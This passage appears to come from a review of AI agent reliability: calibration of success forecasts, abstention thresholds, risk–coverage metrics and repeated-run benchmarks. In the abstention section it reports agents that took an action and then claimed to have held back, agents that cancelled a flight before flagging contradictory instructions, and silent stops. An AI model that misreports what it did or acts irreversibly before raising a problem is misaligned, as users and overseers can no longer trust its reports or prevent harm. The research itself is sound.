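| When the second agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the run | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
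| After the run, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

All three models were overconfident before and after the run. In every case, their forecasts had a worse Brier score than always predicting the model's actual success rate.

For all three models, forecasts made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, but with 100 tasks the differences aren't significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from the task's difficulty.

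Confidence fell as the work went on, but about equally in successful and failed runs, whose averages stayed within 0.05 of each other. A user who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs about as often as failed ones.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. One task was to add a new search field to a library website's software. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would leave the field out of the results and gave it 25%. The change failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

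For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad changes, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, calibrated the ordinary reviews far better, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. But a rising curve can't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and the result resembles the constant forecast of 0.60. For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered confidence more on the bad changes, which is what a user needs, but neither effect was statistically significant.

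In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent, rather than a second agent, to estimate its chance of success after every tool call. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten ranked their runs by chance of success significantly more accurately at the end than after the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

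All the Claude Sonnet models in this experiment became more overconfident as they worked, while Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study lost confidence. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt, whereas an agent judging its own work has just chosen the steps it is judging. Asking both questions about the same runs could show whether the difference in confidence comes from the question or from the models and tasks.

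Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience of failure helps. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence for short programming tasks. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and neither would declining contracts at random. GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly all contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence already contained some information about which tasks it could do, and it began to profit from this when it declined the tasks it was less confident of solving.

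## Selective-risk curves and abstention

An agent that declines the tasks it seems least likely to get right makes fewer errors on the rest, but it also attempts fewer tasks. A selective-risk curve shows the error rate on attempted tasks at each level of abstention, so a user can choose an acceptable point. The quality of that choice depends on the quality of the agent's confidence scores, and the choice remains valid only while future tasks resemble those used to draw the curve.

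### From the reject option to the curve

The idea of abstention comes from pattern recognition. Chow showed in 1970 that a system that can reject cases should use a confidence threshold set by the penalty for rejecting (recounted in Ortiz, 2026, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied how much coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), they proved that, without noise and with a finite set of candidate rules, a system can avoid all errors while rejecting a share of cases that shrinks towards zero as its training data grow. This guarantee does not extend to an agent whose results vary between runs.

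Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the method to deep neural networks, using the highest probability a network assigns to any answer as its confidence. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they accepted the network's answers for 60% of the images. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 2% of those images.

### Costs and the threshold

The user accepts a run if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person. Coverage, the share of runs the user accepts, and selective risk, the share of accepted runs that fail, both depend on this threshold.

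The best threshold follows from two costs. Let E be the cost of accepting a failed run and H the cost of a referral. If a run succeeds with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)E on average and referring it costs H. Accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − H/E.

If a wrong refund costs an airline $30 and a referral costs $10, the confidence threshold for accepting a run is 2/3. Of the ten runs from the previous section, the five with a confidence of 0.70 or more are accepted and the other five are referred. One accepted run fails, so the total cost is $30 + 5 × $10 = $80, compared with $120 for accepting all ten and $100 for referring all ten.

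*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general threshold, a/(a + b), where a is the gain from withholding a wrong result and b is the gain from trusting a correct one. In the refund example, a is $20 and b is $10.

These rules need calibrated confidence. If runs with a stated confidence of 0.70 succeed only half the time, the airline loses money by accepting them. A user who has runs with known outcomes can instead use the observed selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives an identity which, in dollars, becomes

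saving per run = E × coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ),

where τ = 1 − H/E and the comparison is with referring everything. For the five accepted runs, this is $30 × 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.67) = $2 per run, or $20 in total. Accepting runs saves money whenever the selective risk is below H/E, which is one third here.

### Drawing the curve

Lowering the threshold one run at a time gives the whole curve.

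| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accepted failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The risk rises whenever the next run is a failure and falls or stays at zero whenever it is a success. A stricter threshold can therefore give a higher error rate, and here the rate is higher at 40% coverage than at 60%.

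The left end of the curve, where coverage is low, rests on very few runs. If an agent fails 40% of the time and assigns its confidence at random, its three most confident runs will all succeed about 22% of the time. With no failures in three runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk is 63%. At zero coverage, selective risk is undefined. Tied scores can also leave gaps in the curve. An agent that always states 0.60 has no points between 0% and 100% coverage, since any threshold accepts either all of its runs or none.

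The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the plain average of the selective risks, which gives 0.189 for the ten runs. If all six successes had ranked above all four failures, the AURC would have been 0.113. Random rankings would give an average AURC of 0.40, the agent's overall error rate.

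### How seed variance limits abstention

A score fixed before the run can only rank tasks, so its lowest possible selective risk depends on how the success probability p varies across tasks. Agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks, so a score that ranked those six first would give zero risk up to 60% coverage and an AURC of 0.113. Agent B has p = 0.6 on every task, so its expected risk is 40% at every coverage, regardless of the score.

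An agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.3 on the other half can reach a risk of 10% at 50% coverage. Abstaining on more tasks can't lower the risk further, because even its best tasks fail one time in ten. A user who needs a 5% error rate has to improve the agent or use evidence from each run to identify likely failures.

In the repeat study on professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 tasks on every run. Someone who knew its pass rates could have accepted only those tasks, which would have given 14% coverage with no observed failures. Adding the 12 tasks it passed 40% of the time would have doubled the coverage and raised the risk to 30%.

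Evidence from the run removes this limit. The tests from the previous section pass 90% of agent B's successful runs and 30% of its failed ones. If B runs these tests and the user accepts only runs that pass, coverage is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%, and the risk falls to 0.12/0.66 = 18%. Where retries are harmless, B can also retry the rejected tasks and reach almost full coverage at the same 18% risk.

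### Criticisms of AURC

AURC depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the runs. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs and assigns confidence at random has an AURC of about 0.10, which is better than the 0.189 of the ten runs even though its confidence is useless.

AURC also weights failures at the top of the ranking heavily. With ten runs, moving a failure from second place to first raises AURC by 0.10, but moving one from tenth place to ninth raises it by only 0.011. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system's AURC can therefore improve while its accuracy and ranking both get worse. The two made-up agents below illustrate this problem (1 is a success, and the most confident run comes first).

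| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in order of confidence | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.269 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |

The last row is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Generalised risk divides the accepted failures by all runs, not just the accepted ones, so one early failure can't dominate. The area is the chance that, of two runs drawn at random, the first is a failure and ranks above the second. It follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

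AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

For the original ten runs, this gives 0.167 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. Swapping a neighbouring success and failure changes the AUGRC of ten runs by 0.01, wherever they are in the ranking.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways to score confidence on six image datasets, and the choice of evaluation measure changed the top three on five of them. In one case, most of the difference in AURC came from a few confident failures on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Agent benchmarks can have the same problem, because a grader that wrongly fails one very confident run can noticeably worsen the AURC.

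Another fix is to rescale AURC so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The ten runs would score (0.40 − 0.189)/(0.40 − 0.113) = 0.74. Rescaling makes agents with different accuracies easier to compare, but failures ranked early still get extra weight.

A user who knows roughly how many runs a person can review can use the risk at a fixed coverage, such as 0.25 at 80% for the ten runs, instead of the area under the curve. The reverse measure, coverage at a fixed risk, can look very different. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers to school science questions. Compared with ranking by average token probability, self-checking reduced the error at 80% coverage from 37% to 27% and raised the coverage possible at 10% error from 1% to 46%.

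### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that looked safe on past runs may have been lucky. Learn Then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, limits the chance of this. The user picks a maximum risk α, an acceptable chance δ of being wrong, and a list of thresholds from strict to loose, all before looking at the calibration runs (a separate set of runs with known outcomes). For each threshold in turn, the user counts the accepted runs N and the failures among them K. If the true risk were exactly α, the chance of seeing K failures or fewer would be

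Σ C(N,k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)^(N−k), summed from k = 0 to k = K.

If this p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes and the user tries the next one. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails. Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5%, and there are 200 calibration runs.

| Threshold | Accepted runs | Failures | Observed risk | p-value | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0.042 | Yes |
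| 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.034 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 0.047 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 0.141 | No |

The user adopts 0.85, which has a coverage of 45%. The threshold of 0.80 might well be safe too, but 120 runs aren't enough to show it. Even if no accepted run fails, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted runs to pass at these settings, since 0.9²⁸ is still above 0.05. For a maximum risk of 1%, it needs 299. Stopping at the first failure matters because a user who tests a hundred thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to choose one that passed by luck.

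Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, compared Learn Then Test with two simpler methods. One used the model's probabilities without correction, and the other used the observed error rate without a safety margin. With δ set at 10%, the simpler methods exceeded the risk limit on test data in about half of settings, while Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%. The decisions were single yes-or-no judgements, such as whether to block a prompt, and uncertain cases went to a cautious default instead of a person.

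Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the average loss over many possible calibration sets below a limit, so the loss at a particular threshold may still exceed that limit. The standard version also requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens, but selective risk falls whenever the next accepted run is a success. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case in which an earlier adaptation of the method to selective risk exceeds its limit, even with independent samples.

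Generalised risk meets the requirement because accepting more runs can never reduce the number of accepted failures. With n calibration runs, conformal risk control chooses the loosest threshold for which (K + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit. For a 3% limit in the example above, the threshold is again 0.85, since 5/201 is 2.5%. However, at 45% coverage, failures equal to 3% of all runs would be 6.7% of accepted runs.

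Both methods assume that calibration runs and future runs come from the same mix of tasks. The binomial test also requires the runs to be independent, so five runs on each of 40 tasks don't count as 200 independent runs.

A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate the guarantee even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that, above the threshold, 2% of refunds and 20% of rebookings fail. The selective risk is 6.5% if rebookings make up a quarter of accepted runs, but 12.8% if a storm raises their share to 60%.

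*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of question groups. Using a separate threshold for each group removed the observed violations for two of three models on the easier benchmark, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

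Some changes do less harm. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash questions about videos, then cut the frames it received from about 18 to 6. Its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that thresholds tuned on full evidence are unreliable when evidence is missing. But the threshold still protected the user from extra errors in this case, since the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9% and only coverage fell, from 63.7% to 53.7%.

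### Thresholds and trained abstention

A developer can also train a model to decline to answer. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes deferral, in which outside software applies a threshold to a finished answer, from abstention, in which the model itself outputs "I don't know". An application can use both.

TruthRL, a typical training method, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Training this way fixes the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a correct one. The trained model therefore has a single coverage and can't be adjusted for each user the way a threshold can.

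Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at matched coverage, meaning that they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. They then separated two ways of lowering the selective risk r at coverage c:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original error rate, G_ans is the net number of wrong answers the method corrects divided by the number of answered questions, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is 0. At 60% coverage, the threshold withholds four of the ten runs, three of them failures, and the formula gives 0.40/0.60 − (0.40/0.60) × 0.75 = 0.17, as in the earlier table.

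When the threshold used a simple probability score, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. When it used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, the share rose to 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage, which averaged 5 points of risk, came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model only for accuracy and then applied a threshold. At matched coverage, its risk was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other models trained to abstain, and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage over TruthRL is uncertain because the threshold did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight. Even if the threshold only matches trained abstention, it is more useful because the user can adjust it, whereas retraining TruthRL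 with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage.

This comparison used three open-weight models and short factual questions. The best-performing threshold relied on the model's internal states, which most commercial agents don't expose.

### Results from whole agent runs

Few published curves cover multi-step runs, and those that do show that thresholds help. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores an agent's actions by the probabilities that a second model assigns to them, so it doesn't need the agent's own probabilities. The agent succeeded on 77.2% of 149 τ²-bench runs. Accepting only the more confident half of the runs raised the success rate to 86.7%, which corresponds to 10 failures in the 75 accepted runs and 24 in the other 74. The AURC was 0.149, compared with 0.228 for random abstention. A perfect ranking would have scored about 0.03, so the method achieved about two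 fifths of the possible improvement. With 75 accepted runs, the 95% interval for the selective risk is about 7% to 23%.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) dropped the least confident 10% of cases and found that accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 4.8 points across 36 settings, some of which used single questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, accuracy rose 8.7 points, from 80.5% to 89.2%. Dropping only failures would have given 89.4%, so nearly every dropped run was a failure. This is one of the paper's best results, and it is little evidence of how well the method would find the remaining half of the failures.

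Comparing repeated runs also helps predict success, but it requires extra runs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) measured how closely a τ²-bench run matched other sampled runs of the same task. The average AUROC for predicting success was 0.63 with one comparison run and 0.68 with three. Comparing only the first action was almost useless (0.52 to 0.54), because agents nearly always start with a message to the customer. A user relying on this method therefore couldn't stop a failing run early.

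*READY or Not* (2026) applies the curve to deployment. It uses selective risk, cost and the amount of human oversight to determine whether a company's agent and its reviewers together meet a reliability target for the whole workflow.

### Abstaining in time

A language model changes nothing when it withholds an answer, but an agent may have already acted, for example by cancelling a flight, by the time it gives up. The burden of stopping then includes repairing what the agent has done.

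This changes the threshold. In the refund example, an error costs $30 and a referral costs $10, so the agent should refer a request if its chance of success is below 67%. If it has already made half of the changes and reversing them costs another $15, stopping costs $25, so it should stop only if its chance of finishing correctly is below 1 − 25/30 = 17%. The money already spent on computing doesn't affect the threshold, because it is gone either way. Abstention is therefore most valuable just before the first action that is hard to reverse, when the agent has gathered evidence but changed nothing.

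Agents often fail to abstain when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records, makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

On average, models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for abstention. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each got both tasks right in just over 59% of pairs. Gemini was correct on 90.5% of the action tasks and 65.4% of the abstention tasks, while Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus would be the safer choice where errors are a bigger problem than referrals, and Gemini would be more useful where the reverse is true.

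Each model ran each task only once, so the scores can't separate dependable judgement from luck. For both leading models, the share of pairs with both halves correct is close to the product of the success rates on each half, as expected if success on one half were unrelated to success on the other. The models also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

When the reason to abstain appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it. Timing matters because an agent can act before it raises a problem, as when seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that her rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Agents were not clearly more careful when a mistake would change data. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that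 altered data and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

Software outside the agent can enforce the check. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask a question, do a limited check or hand the task over.

Asking the customer a question is often the cheapest of these options. Suppose a customer wants to move her flight to Friday and there are two Friday flights. If the agent guesses, it is wrong half the time, and at $30 per error the average cost is $15. A referral costs $10. If a question costs $1 in delay and raises the chance of success to 95%, the average cost is $1 + 0.05 × $30 = $2.50. A question doesn't help if the customer can't supply what is missing, for example when a payment tool is down.

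An ordinary risk–coverage curve divides runs into accepted and rejected, so it can't represent a request for clarification. Liu and colleagues count such a request as a correct abstention, just like a refusal, so their scores don't show whether agents ask when asking would let them complete the task. They do count silent stops separately. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent did nothing harmful but never told the user that it had held back or why.

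## Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

In Princeton's comparison of two years of model releases, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Some newer models outside that comparison repeat their successes far more often than their predecessors did, although one of them is less accurate. The size of the gap between reliability and accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark and on how researchers define reliability.

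### The Princeton trend

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench's airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA's research questions. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but accept that other differences between the benchmarks may be responsible.

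The conclusion rests on an overall score, the unweighted average of scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, each between 0 and 1. Consistency covers outcomes, paths and resource use. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. Robustness is the average of three ratios, each capped at 1, that compare accuracy under tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions with normal accuracy. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and otherwise behaves well.

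The parts of reliability improved unevenly. Calibration improved and recent models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, but outcome consistency remained modest. Tool faults and format changes did little harm to most models, old or new, so the ratios measuring their effects had little room to rise.

Reworded instructions caused more trouble. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, and some models lost much more accuracy than others. The latest models showed modest improvements. An agent may therefore handle a tool timeout but fail because a customer asks to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription".

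Princeton's public tracker now lists 15 agents. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability hasn't risen nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### What raises the overall score

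The table gives averages, calculated from the tracker's scores, for the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents.

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

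Accuracy and overall reliability rise together, with a correlation of 0.92 over the 15 agents. The gains of 0.12 in reliability and 44 percentage points in accuracy aren't directly comparable, because even the weakest agents have high reliability scores. A fairer comparison uses the distance from a perfect score. The most accurate agents have closed about 65% of that gap in accuracy and 44% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but less than in the raw gains.

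About 70% of the gain in the overall score comes from predictability, which partly measures accuracy. If an agent always claims to be certain, its Brier score equals its failure rate, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Raising such an agent's accuracy from 33% to 77% would add 0.15 to its overall score, even if its confidence remained useless. Without predictability, the gain in the table would be only 0.05. The gain therefore depends heavily on the equal weights, and the separate scores are more useful to someone who cares mainly about repeatable results.

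Outcome consistency counts repeated failures as well as repeated successes, but the tracker's figures are enough to separate the two. With five runs per task, the within-task variance is about 5/4 × (1 − outcome consistency)/4, and subtracting it from accuracy gives pass^2. On this calculation, a run that follows a success also succeeds about 72% of the time for the five least accurate agents and 92% of the time for the five most accurate. A run that follows a failure also fails 87% and 75% of the time. The two changes partly cancel, so outcome consistency rises only from 0.71 to 0.81. **Users who want successes to repeat have gained more than the consistency score suggests.**

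### Near-complete repeatability on desktop tasks

The clearest counterexample to the Princeton trend comes from *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), which mainly measures how fast agents operate a desktop computer. The paper also reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 OSWorld tasks, with reasoning effort set to low, which limits how much the model thinks before acting. An algorithm picked the 50 tasks so that agents' scores on them would resemble their scores on a larger set of 295.

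| Number of runs passed | Standard input and output | Fast input and output |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 42 tasks | 40 tasks |
| Four | 2 tasks | 4 tasks |
| One | 0 tasks | 1 task |
| None | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |

With standard input and output, Astra's accuracy was 87.2% and its pass^5 was 84%. Nearly all of its failures were on six tasks that it never solved, so its results closely resemble those of agent A. How it solved tasks still varied between runs. When cleaning up a list of film titles in a spreadsheet, it passed every time but needed between two and seven batches of actions. In the slowest run, it entered formulas row by row, and in the fastest, it filled the whole column at once.

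The fast version returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with two or three seconds normally, so the agent may see the screen before a menu has opened. Five tasks had mixed results with the fast version, up from two. This is consistent with desktop timing causing some of the variation, but the difference is too small to establish it.

For comparison, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested a GPT-5 agent on 361 OSWorld tasks, and it passed only 45.4% of them in all three runs. The experiments used different scaffolds and task sets, so the model may not account for the whole improvement.

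Astra's result also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers reran any runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, and they had screened the benchmark for tasks that depend on the internet. The benchmark is nearly too easy for current models. On OSWorld2, a harder successor, Astra averaged 68.2% at the same effort with partial credit, and the researchers didn't repeat those runs to see whether its successes were equally stable.

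Five runs per task are also too few to establish very high reliability. On the 44 tasks it could do, Astra failed 2 of 220 runs, or 0.9%. If every task had that failure rate, Astra would complete 100 runs in a row only 40% of the time. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.1% to 3%, so its true reliability could be much better or much worse.

### Twenty runs of each business task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* tests agents more strictly by repeating each of its 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. As in τ-bench, the grader checks the final database after a conversation with a simulated user, so an agent fails if it makes the right refund but also changes an unrelated order.

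The table sorts the tasks by how often each model passed them. The last column is the share of tasks a model passed every time, out of those it passed at least once.

| Model | Accuracy | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed | Always, of those ever passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 | 19% |
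| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 | 25% |

Reliability has not consistently lagged behind accuracy in these results. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, accuracy about doubled, while the number of tasks passed on every run more than tripled. Among the OpenAI models, accuracy fell from GPT-5.4 to Astra, but the number of tasks passed on every run nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer such tasks than the older GPT-5.4, so progress wasn't steady.

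Astra is more consistent in both its passes and its failures. It failed 147 tasks on every run, three times as many as GPT-5.4. A company that can identify those tasks in advance could give them to people and rely on Astra for much of the rest. A company that can easily check results and retry would be better off with Kimi K3, which passed all but 31 tasks at least once.

### Longer tasks

Most repeated-run experiments use tasks that a person could finish in minutes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varied the task length. The researchers wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

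Task length mattered more in software engineering, where the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, than in document processing, where it fell from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores give partial credit for completed subtasks, so they don't measure how often agents succeeded in all three runs. The researchers note that the time a person takes on a task is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, which may be why some long document tasks were no harder than short ones. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake is fatal, an agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

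The ranking of models also changed with task length, and some models moved several places between medium and very long tasks. A user with long jobs could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on short benchmarks. A memory scaffold meant to help agents keep track of long tasks didn't improve the long-task scores of any of the ten models.

Khanal and colleagues also propose a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success rates over long tasks divided by the variance over short ones. It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group, and they read a high value as a sign of capability. However, the factor measures variation across tasks, not across repeated runs of one task. Suppose a strong model passes 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and it either always passes or always fails each task. Its variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, a factor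 of 5.3, although its results never vary between runs. A weaker model that drops from 50% to 10% has a factor of 0.36. The factor may therefore mostly reflect average accuracy at the two lengths.

### What METR's 80% time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also studies how a model's success rate changes with task length, measured as the time skilled people need for each task. It fits a curve to this relationship. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

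An 80% horizon of two hours doesn't show whether a model completes a particular two-hour task dependably. The model might complete four fifths of such tasks every time and the rest never, or it might complete every task 80% of the time. Pass^8 would be 80% in the first case and 17% in the second. Khanal and colleagues make the same criticism of the 50% horizon.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. Models can therefore complete longer and longer tasks with an 80% success rate, but many users need a much higher rate.

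The fitted curve shows how much shorter tasks may have to be for a model to complete them at a higher success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. On a curve like METR's, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, its 99% horizon would be about three minutes. That figure is only illustrative, because estimates at such high success rates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of faulty tasks.

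### Whether reliability follows from capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving accuracy makes separate attention to reliability unnecessary only in the limit of perfect accuracy. At that limit, p is 1 on every task, so pass^k is also 1 for every k, and an agent can truthfully state complete confidence because it always succeeds. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones.

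An agent that rarely fails a task can still be unlikely to complete a long series of runs without a failure. With a success probability of p = 0.99 per run, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, and with p = 0.999 it is 90%. For a 95% chance, the agent can fail only about once in 1,950 runs. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore more than doubles the chance of 100 successes, though it hardly changes a leaderboard score.

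The evidence supports the objection where accuracy is high and contradicts it where accuracy is moderate. Astra's results on OSWorld fit the objection, because an agent that can comfortably do most of a benchmark will usually repeat its successes. On the business tasks, where accuracy is moderate, Kimi K3 and Astra differ by one point in accuracy, but Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it always passes.

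High averages can also hide a few unstable tasks. Suppose an agent always passes 98 of 100 tasks and passes the other two half the time. Its accuracy is 99% and its pass^20 is 98%, but if one of those two tasks is the monthly payroll, the agent will fail at payroll about half the time. An agent that passes every task 99% of the time has the same accuracy and a lower pass^20 of 82%, but no task on which it fails often. Success rates for individual tasks reveal this difference, which neither average shows.

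Accuracy and pass^k also count every failure equally. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, two file-management agents both succeed 80% of the time, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents. A small experiment can easily miss rare destructive failures. If one occurs in every 1,000 runs on average, the 250 runs of Astra with standard input and output would have a 78% chance of containing none, whereas the 10,140 runs of each model on the business tasks would contain about ten.

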